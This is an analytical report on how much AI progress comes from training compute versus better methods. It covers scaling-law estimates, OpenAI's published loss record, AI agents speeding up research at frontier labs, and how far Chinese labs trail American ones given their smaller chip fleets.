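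At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolated gains since LSTMs are 352-fold from early Transformers, 3.7-fold from the better balance and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together they multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the same discoveries may have produced a gain of only about 20-fold.

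The 2023 figure is an extrapolation to some 100,000 times the compute of the largest experiments, since a 29-million-parameter model trained with the Chinchilla balance uses about 10^17 FLOP. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25%. But researchers have put far more work into tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might do less badly at scale. The experiments also didn't measure gains from better data, which Patel and Han later put at 12-fold, or cover reasoning models.

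Mertens and colleagues found hints of the same pattern when they ran their regression separately on 61 smaller and 61 larger models from major developers. The coefficients imply that shared progress was worth less than twofold for the smaller models and about 50-fold for the larger ones. Both figures have very wide margins of error, and errors in the compute estimates for closed models could have inflated the second. Still, 7.5-fold may be much too low for frontier models.

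### Sixfold a year, with a wide margin

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the statistics behind the ECI, also contains an estimate of how fast efficiency improves. Ho and colleagues assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute in FLOP and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with one recipe, so that only compute differed within each family. With k known, they could calculate b for other models and follow it over time. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

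The estimate depends heavily on k, and only three model families were usable, all of them Llama. Llama 2 gives about fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 about twentyfold. The full range is from onefold, meaning no progress, to fiftyfold. The estimate also assumes that methods are worth the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of this kind by almost a factor of ten.

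On the paper's scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.30. This implies that compute accounted for a little under half of the rise. Over the range of k, methods could account for anything from a fifth to nine-tenths of it.

Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open project that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73. The post roughly divides that 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from running the chips better and 8-fold from data. Algorithms and data together would then account for a 40-fold improvement in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards,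 and if newer methods work better at scale, the gains measured on a model that size should be small.

The same post describes how progress can be counted twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to run. If engineers then get utilisation back to 60%, the lab may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, even though the run's total FLOP already includes it. The post suggests that Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year includes some gains of this type.

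### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) covers the period after these studies end. It reports the losses of 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of their training data. Pachocki published the record even though it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

The measure, log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens in the test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced new results in mathematics. Equivalently, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the right token rose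 from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the record and found the break between them in February 2026. Loss fell 7.1 times as fast after the break as before it. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the speed-up doesn't depend on that model.

The extra compute needed for such a fall depends on the floor and the exponent in OpenAI's scaling law, which outsiders don't know. Suppose the loss drops from 0.90 to 0.80 with an unchanged recipe. With no floor and the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers, this takes about 3.5 times the compute, an ordinary step between generations. With a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.05, it takes more than 300 times. No lab could have increased its runs that much in a few months, so in that case better methods or data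 would have to explain most of the fall. Raschka wishes OpenAI had plotted the losses against training FLOP, which would resolve much of the uncertainty.

gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. It could then apply two years of research at once and follow up with larger runs on chips it already had. In that case, the sevenfold figure compares a period of catching up with the stall before it. Loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.76 by November 2026, an average of 0.04 a year, which is less than twice the rate before the break. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but the explanation fits the dates, and it would mean that larger runs and better methods both contributed.

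The measurements have problems too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The test set is also small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact but accepts that it could be.

Capability has not yet risen as sharply as loss has fallen, and the ECI shows no comparable break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. A model that predicts each token better may gain less from writing out a long chain of reasoning. This is still a hypothesis, but the gap between the two measures is a good reason not to assume that AI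 progress has sped up sevenfold because the fall in loss has.

### Why the estimates conflict

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, while Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains. Several differences between the accounts could explain the contradiction, and the published numbers are good enough to test most of them.

The MIT sample ends in March 2025, with GPT-4.5 as its best model. Five months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. This gain equals a full year of frontier progress, probably without a larger run. At Ho and colleagues' value of k, OpenAI would have needed 28 times the compute to get the same gain from scale alone.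 The sample's end date therefore matters a good deal, but the sample still covers part of the past few years, the period Kaplan was writing about.

The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 came largely from reinforcement learning, which is almost entirely missing from Mertens and colleagues' sample. They excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. With those ten included, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. Ten models out of more than 800 are too few to show much about what happened once every leading lab had adopted reinforcement learning.

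The best ECI scores began rising faster in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread with new posts in late 2026, traces that change to OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor, about two, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both labs got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with research. In either case, a change in how the labs worked explains two separate jumps better than steadily growing fleets do.

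The choice of test seems to matter less. MMLU-Pro might favour compute because it rewards knowledge, which larger models tend to have more of, but compute's share at the frontier was still 73–75% when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on difficult mathematics problems. Methods did make more difference in mathematics. Shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the spread between a developer's efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

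A more serious problem is that the compute figures for closed models are guesses. For 16 of these models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect, a website that tracks AI models. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was still the largest run Epoch knew of more than a year after GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used at most 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the coefficients stay the same, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2, compared with a total gain of 2.5. About half of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency also disappears. Mertens and colleagues still found compute to be the main source of frontier progress when they left out the 16 models, so bad guesses alone didn't produce the result.

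The starting point has a larger effect. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the sample for the first period, but OpenAI had released a better one, GPT-4, in March 2023. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 25 times Llama 2's compute. Starting from Llama 2 therefore miscounts Meta's lag behind OpenAI as frontier progress. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew at most 25-fold if the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is right. The developer term cancels out because both models come from OpenAI.

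A simple calculation shows how much this changes. If effective compute is E = C × A, compute's share of its growth is

share = ln(growth in C) / (ln(growth in C) + ln(growth in A))

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues' figures | 5,000-fold | 7.5-fold | 81% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, lower compute estimate | 25-fold | 7.5-fold | 62% |
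| Notable models, with Ho and colleagues' efficiency estimate | 4.1-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 44% |
| A lab that only doubles its training runs each year | 2-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 28% |

The last row is hypothetical, but it shows how Kaplan could be right about Anthropic while compute remained important across the field. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. If its training runs grew slowly, most of its progress must have come from something other than larger runs. Outsiders can't check this properly without knowing how much compute each model used.

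Part of the conflict also comes from the difference between two questions: why models differ at a given time, and why the best ones improve. In the MIT sample, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. With such a wide range, compute is bound to explain much of the difference in performance. If every lab used 10^26 FLOP, compute would explain none of the differences between their models, even though none could have been trained without it.

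Whether a lab overtakes its rivals depends more on how the labs differ at a given time than on what drives the field's progress over time. A method that every lab adopts can drive most of that progress and leave the ranking unchanged. A lab can have an advantage in compute even if compute accounts for less than half of the field's progress.

The remaining disagreement is about how large compute's share is. After the corrections for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, its share up to early 2025 looks closer to 60% than to 80–90%, and it would be lower if shared progress exceeded 7.5-fold for large models. Since then, it has probably been below half for at least some labs, given GPT-5 and the Claude models. Both figures are rough, but they are far enough below 100% that a lab with better methods could make up for a severalfold shortage of compute.

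### What a larger lab gains from the same method

The formula for the share treats C and A as independent, but methods that work better at larger scale link them. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even if nobody improves either design. The exponent of f(C) is therefore ln(1.63) / ln(4.1), or about 0.35. If two labs switch from LSTMs to Transformers and one has ten times the compute, the larger lab gains about 2.2 times (10^0.35) as much from the switch. With a hundred times the compute, it gains about five times as much.

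Switching from LSTMs to Transformers improves both labs' models, but it also widens the larger lab's lead, even if the smaller lab copies the method perfectly. Transformers have an exponent of 0.093 in these experiments, which implies about 0.061 for LSTMs. If the larger lab has ten times the compute, the part of its loss above the floor is 13% lower than the smaller lab's when both train LSTMs, and 19% lower when both train Transformers.

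This can also make progress seem to continue after the discoveries have stopped. A series of ever larger Transformers seems to become more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, even though it doesn't improve at all compared with the first Transformer in the series. Much of the rapid efficiency gain reported at the frontier may therefore be unavailable to a small lab at its own scale.

Most improvements don't behave like this. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the components researchers had added to the Transformer since 2017, the exponent hardly changed, so those components save about the same proportion of compute at every size they tested. The Transformer and the Chinchilla balance are exceptions, and every serious lab has had both for years.

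Scale-dependent gains also build up slowly when compute grows slowly. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a company that triples its training compute between two generations. Its new methods give a gain of about 3.3-fold at the new scale and 2.5-fold at the old one, so a rival training with a third of the compute would still get most of the benefit. In a second hypothetical example, mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, give a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. A lab training at the smaller scale would get almost none of the benefit, but it would have 100,000 times less compute.

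Labs near the frontier are much closer together than that. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would lose a factor of about two on a method as scale-dependent as the Transformer, and nothing on most other methods. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress, may also have scale-dependent effects, though this is uncertain. If it does, it would favour the labs with the most chips even after every lab had learned how to use it.

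## Whether finding better methods also takes a large fleet

A lab that wants to overtake a larger rival needs methods of its own, because the rival can also copy published ones. Researchers usually find out whether a method works by training models with it, on the same chips the lab uses for its other work. A lab with more chips can test more ideas, or test them in larger models, so in the formula E = C × A a large fleet may raise A (algorithmic efficiency) as well as C (training compute). To the extent that it does, better methods and more compute are not separate alternatives.

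OpenAI's 2024 budget fits this argument. Denain and Wu estimated that only about a tenth of its research and development compute went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. OpenAI could have made its final runs ten times as large for the same money, so it presumably thought the experiments were worth more. But it may not have needed all of them, since a lab with plenty of chips can run tests that one with fewer chips would skip.

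Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, divides research compute differently from the OpenAI estimate, which separates final runs from everything else, so its figures can't be used to check that estimate. AI-driven research and development took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July, and safety work took about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic also noted that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. Some kinds of research need few chips, and a small lab can concentrate on those.

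### What the methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 cost to discover

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to measure how much compute it takes to discover better methods. Barnett lists 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in two model series. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the computing power of the hardware. The two measures differ because some ideas need long training runs, while others need many chips for a short time.

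The table converts some of Barnett's figures into time on eight H100s, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation.

| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 1 hour |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 5 hours |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts a model's parameters in training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2 hours |
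| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up part of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 3 days |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads training across many chips | negligible | needs about 50 H100s at once |

A lab limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019, could still have found about half of the innovations. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in the targeted countries.

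The compute needed to find better methods is rising, however. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the power of the hardware grew 2.1-fold across the catalogue. If those trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. That many H100s would still be less than 0.1% of the fleet OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

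These figures leave out failures, which may well use the most compute. Suppose only one idea in a hundred works and each failure takes as much compute as a success. A discovery with a published figure of 10^24 FLOP would then take 10^26 FLOP in all, more than most of 2026's Claude models took to train. In practice labs can stop bad experiments early, and Barnett expects researchers with few chips to do so more often. But Barnett also counted only the first paper on each idea, and proving that an idea works in a large model can take much more compute than the original research.

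The sample also excludes reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret. It therefore shows that small teams made many of the discoveries everyone now relies on, but it is weaker evidence that a small lab could find the next secret method before a large one does.

### If experiments set the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite extreme, that experiment compute is the only input to better methods and extra researchers make no difference. They then ask how slower growth in compute would affect AI's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

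The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is now experiment compute (not effective compute, as elsewhere). The constant λ sets how strongly more experiments speed up discovery, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay steady, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so

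growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If experiment and training compute grow at the same rate, A × C and the time horizon both grow in proportion to compute. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, compute would take two years to grow as much as it used to in one, so the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

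To check the model, they compared versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that differ in size but use the same methods within each family. In both families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as the theory predicts, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. This supports the first equation but doesn't test the assumption that accounts for much of the forecast delay, which is that only compute produces better methods.

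The same equations describe two labs that share no ideas. If λ/β is 1 and both labs' compute grows at the same rate, a lab with ten times its rival's experiment compute ends up with methods ten times as efficient. If it also has ten times the training compute, it has a hundred times the effective compute, a lead that would be very hard to overcome. But ideas do spread, and the advantage in A shrinks with every method the rival learns about.

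### Can researchers replace chips?

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers' labour to the model. They find that the forecast stays the same if labour grows as fast as compute. If labour grows faster, which AI agents could make possible, progress may slow less. How far labour can make up for compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two.

Suppose every idea takes a week of one researcher's time and a week on 100 chips. A lab with ten researchers and 1,000 chips can test ten ideas a week. If it hires 90 more people, it will have 100 ideas a week but can still test only ten, because each test needs 100 chips. In this case, labour and compute are perfect complements. But if the new researchers can reject most bad ideas by analysis, or design tests that use a tenth of the chips, labour partly replaces compute.

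The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. A standard formula for research output, giving labour L and experiment compute E equal weight, is

output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With both inputs set to 1 at the start, the formula gives these results:

| σ | Output with ten times the labour and the same compute | Labour needed to match a rival with ten times the experiment compute |
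|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 times the rival's |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.8 times the rival's |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2, a small lab with more or better researchers could plausibly find methods as quickly as a much larger one. If σ is 0.5, the small lab would produce only a fifth of its rival's output, even with unlimited labour.

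In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the records of four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. Their alternative model, which allows for experiments that have to grow with the largest training runs, gives a σ of about zero. For example, if a useful test takes 1% of the compute of a frontier run, a lab that triples both its research compute and the compute it uses for each frontier run can't do any more tests than before.

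The data come from only four firms, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate research compute and wages from limited records. So the need for a large fleet depends mainly on whether small experiments are informative enough, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes as unclear.

Barnett's figures suggest that small experiments are often enough to find better methods. The compute behind published discoveries grew about 2.5-fold a year, while training compute for notable models grew about fourfold, so a typical discovery used a shrinking share of the compute in a frontier run. Even the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, beat older designs in experiments that took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. But small tests can mislead. A lab without large runs might never have noticed the mistake in the 2020 advice on how to balance model size against the amount of training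 text.

A σ near zero therefore seems too low for most methods, though it may be about right for the few whose effects appear only at scale. A small lab can find many improvements, but it is more likely than a large one to miss those few methods or to trust a result that fails in a larger model.

### Agents as researchers

AI agents now do much of the labour. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though it did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic got these figures by listing about 15,000 tasks from internal records and having Claude assess how much of each task AI had done. Because Claude was rating its own contribution, the trend is more useful than the exact percentage.

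OpenAI published comparable figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. In October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) adds that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

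Running these agents doesn't yet take a very large fleet. At $3.50 to $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly what Anthropic and Google seem to pay SpaceX, $2,400 a day would rent about 25 H100e around the clock. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who each used that much, they would need 50,000 H100e, or 3% of what the company was using at the end of 2025. The total could be higher, because a few heavy users could push the average well above the median, or lower, because list prices include a profit margin. A smaller lab could afford many agents, but would find it harder to afford all the experiments they proposed.

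### How much faster research has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on the results. A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models.

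METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. If nostalgebraist is right that the cause was a late boost from reinforcement learning, AI's help explains much less of the acceleration.

If METR is right, agents must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimates how much more. Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally (the σ = 1 row in the table), labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty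 about the speed-up, Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase. New ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses that Anthropic now needs about a tenfold increase. Staff informally report about twelvefold.

Earlier evidence implied a smaller gain. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and calculates that they became √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa then applies a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

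research speed-up = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Increasing labour 2.8 times with compute unchanged speeds up research by a factor of 1.8. Tripling compute with labour unchanged speeds it up by a factor of 1.6. The gain from labour could be smaller, because AI may write longer code than people do, or code that nobody needs.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR gives AI too much credit. If agents make researchers several times as productive, a lab has good reason to expand its research compute to match, because the extra ideas are of little use until someone tests them. When both inputs increase equally, Greenblatt's formula assigns 55% of the credit to labour and 45% to compute. Agents would then account for 44 points of METR's 80%, and the additional research compute for 36.

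METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a lab can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow faster. Anthropic's fleet grew nearly sixfold in 2025, which makes it plausible, though serving customers took much of the new capacity. The main weakness of Tadepalli's argument is that it assumes additional compute costs no more than the compute Anthropic already had. That is probably wrong during a shortage, so Anthropic may have expanded its experiments by less than the formula recommends.

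### A larger fleet or a better model

AI-led research makes both chips and better models more valuable. Agents make ideas and code easy to produce, so research is limited more by how many experiments a lab can run, and each extra chip for testing is worth more. With a better model, a lab can get more useful research out of the same chips.

By a rough estimate from Greenblatt's formula, a lab with a third of its rival's research compute could match the rival's speed if its model made its researchers about 2.5 times as productive as the rival's. With a tenth of the compute, they would have to be 6.6 times as productive. The first gap looks possible to close, given how quickly Claude's share of the work at Anthropic rose in six months. Closing the second would take an exceptional lead in models, and no model would be good enough if labour can replace compute less easily than the formula assumes.

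A lab without the best model can sometimes pay to use it. This limits the advantage of having built it, but only for models that are on sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have stronger models internally than the ones they sell.

SpaceX has rented chips to Anthropic, whose model is better than Grok at directing experiments. Grok would benefit more from those chips if it caught up with Claude at this work, but by then Anthropic might have used them to improve Claude further.

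The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress. If several labs reached that point at about the same time, differences in human talent would matter much less and differences in fleet size much more. Until then, research can also stall on tasks that AI agents can't do, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes among several possible bottlenecks.

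### What Anthropic redacted

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic can spend almost $10 billion a quarter on compute, so a lab with far fewer chips might face bottlenecks that Anthropic doesn't. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how much the finding depends on the company's ability to get more chips.

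Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, according to Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the full version. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Without knowing how much Anthropic's experiment compute grew, nobody outside the company can settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli. It is also unclear whether agents mainly find better ideas or run more tests. If they mainly find better ideas, a small lab with a good model could benefit almost as much as a large one, whereas running more tests favours the large lab.

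The full data might not settle these points either, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that its rivals could use some of what it knows without having its fleet.

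## How Chinese labs keep close with less hardware

A small fleet limits a lab's training runs and experiments, yet the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Fable 5.2, had 368.

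The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown daily since and will keep growing until a better open-weight model comes out. The figure is probably an underestimate, because Raschka compares Kimi with the next closed model above it.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

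These figures leave out Chinese models with private weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched it in mid-November and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The figures also don't show what a lag of a few months means in practice, since a model well short of the frontier can still do difficult work. Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, could turn Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks.

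### The gap in hardware

Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times China's compute and leads by six to nine months. Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis from the research group Forethought.

Huawei built one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and from that how much IT power each building could support. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales. The three buildings in operation probably hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, at 0.76 H100e each, and 8,000 older 910Bs. That makes about 81,000 H100e (90%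 interval 36,000 to 141,000), or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the site's IT power as 170 megawatts, or about 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with about 1,100 for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. China has abundant electricity, so getting enough chips is the greater difficulty. Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. These equal about 690,000 H100e, or 40% of what OpenAI alone was using in December 2025.

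Huawei can't easily make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 4% of Nvidia's total compute. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

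In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering investors' questions, and was unusually specific about the company's chips in a transcript that later leaked. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), Liang said DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. At 2.5 H100e each, those 4,000 would be 10,000 H100e, less than 1% of OpenAI's fleet. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, so this isn't its total.

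Chinese labs are also short of money. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan blamed limited capital as well as export controls for their lack of compute. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

### The lag that hardware alone would produce

Suppose two labs have equally good methods and the leader has R times as much training compute. Its effective compute is then R times its rival's. If effective compute at the frontier grows g-fold a year, the leader was at its rival's present level t years ago, where g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives:

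lag in years = ln R / ln g

If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, g is 24, and with R = 10 the lag is about 9 months. If training runs stopped growing, g would be 6, and the same R would give a lag of about 15 months. Conversely, a three-month lag implies that the leader's effective advantage is only 2.2-fold if g is 24, and 1.6-fold if g is 6.

The gap between individual American and Chinese labs is probably less than tenfold, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a leading Chinese one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an older analysis, puts OpenAI at 5–10% of the world's compute and DeepSeek at barely 1%, a ratio of at least five.

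| Leader's advantage (R) | Basis | Lag if g = 24 | Lag if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Lab to lab (Parrack) | 4.7 months | 8.4 months |
| 5 | OpenAI and DeepSeek, low end (AI Futures Project) | 6.1 months | 10.8 months |
| 7 | Country to country (Wang) | 7.3 months | 13.0 months |
| 9 | Country to country (Parrack) | 8.3 months | 14.7 months |

If R = 3.5 and effective compute grows 24-fold a year (g = 24), a Chinese lab using the same methods as the leaders would be 4.7 months behind. That is close to Mozilla's 4.4 months and the four-month average that Epoch AI found on the ECI in early 2026, so there would be little left to explain. If R = 9 and g = 6, a three-month lag would mean that Chinese labs were getting almost six times as much out of their compute as the leaders.

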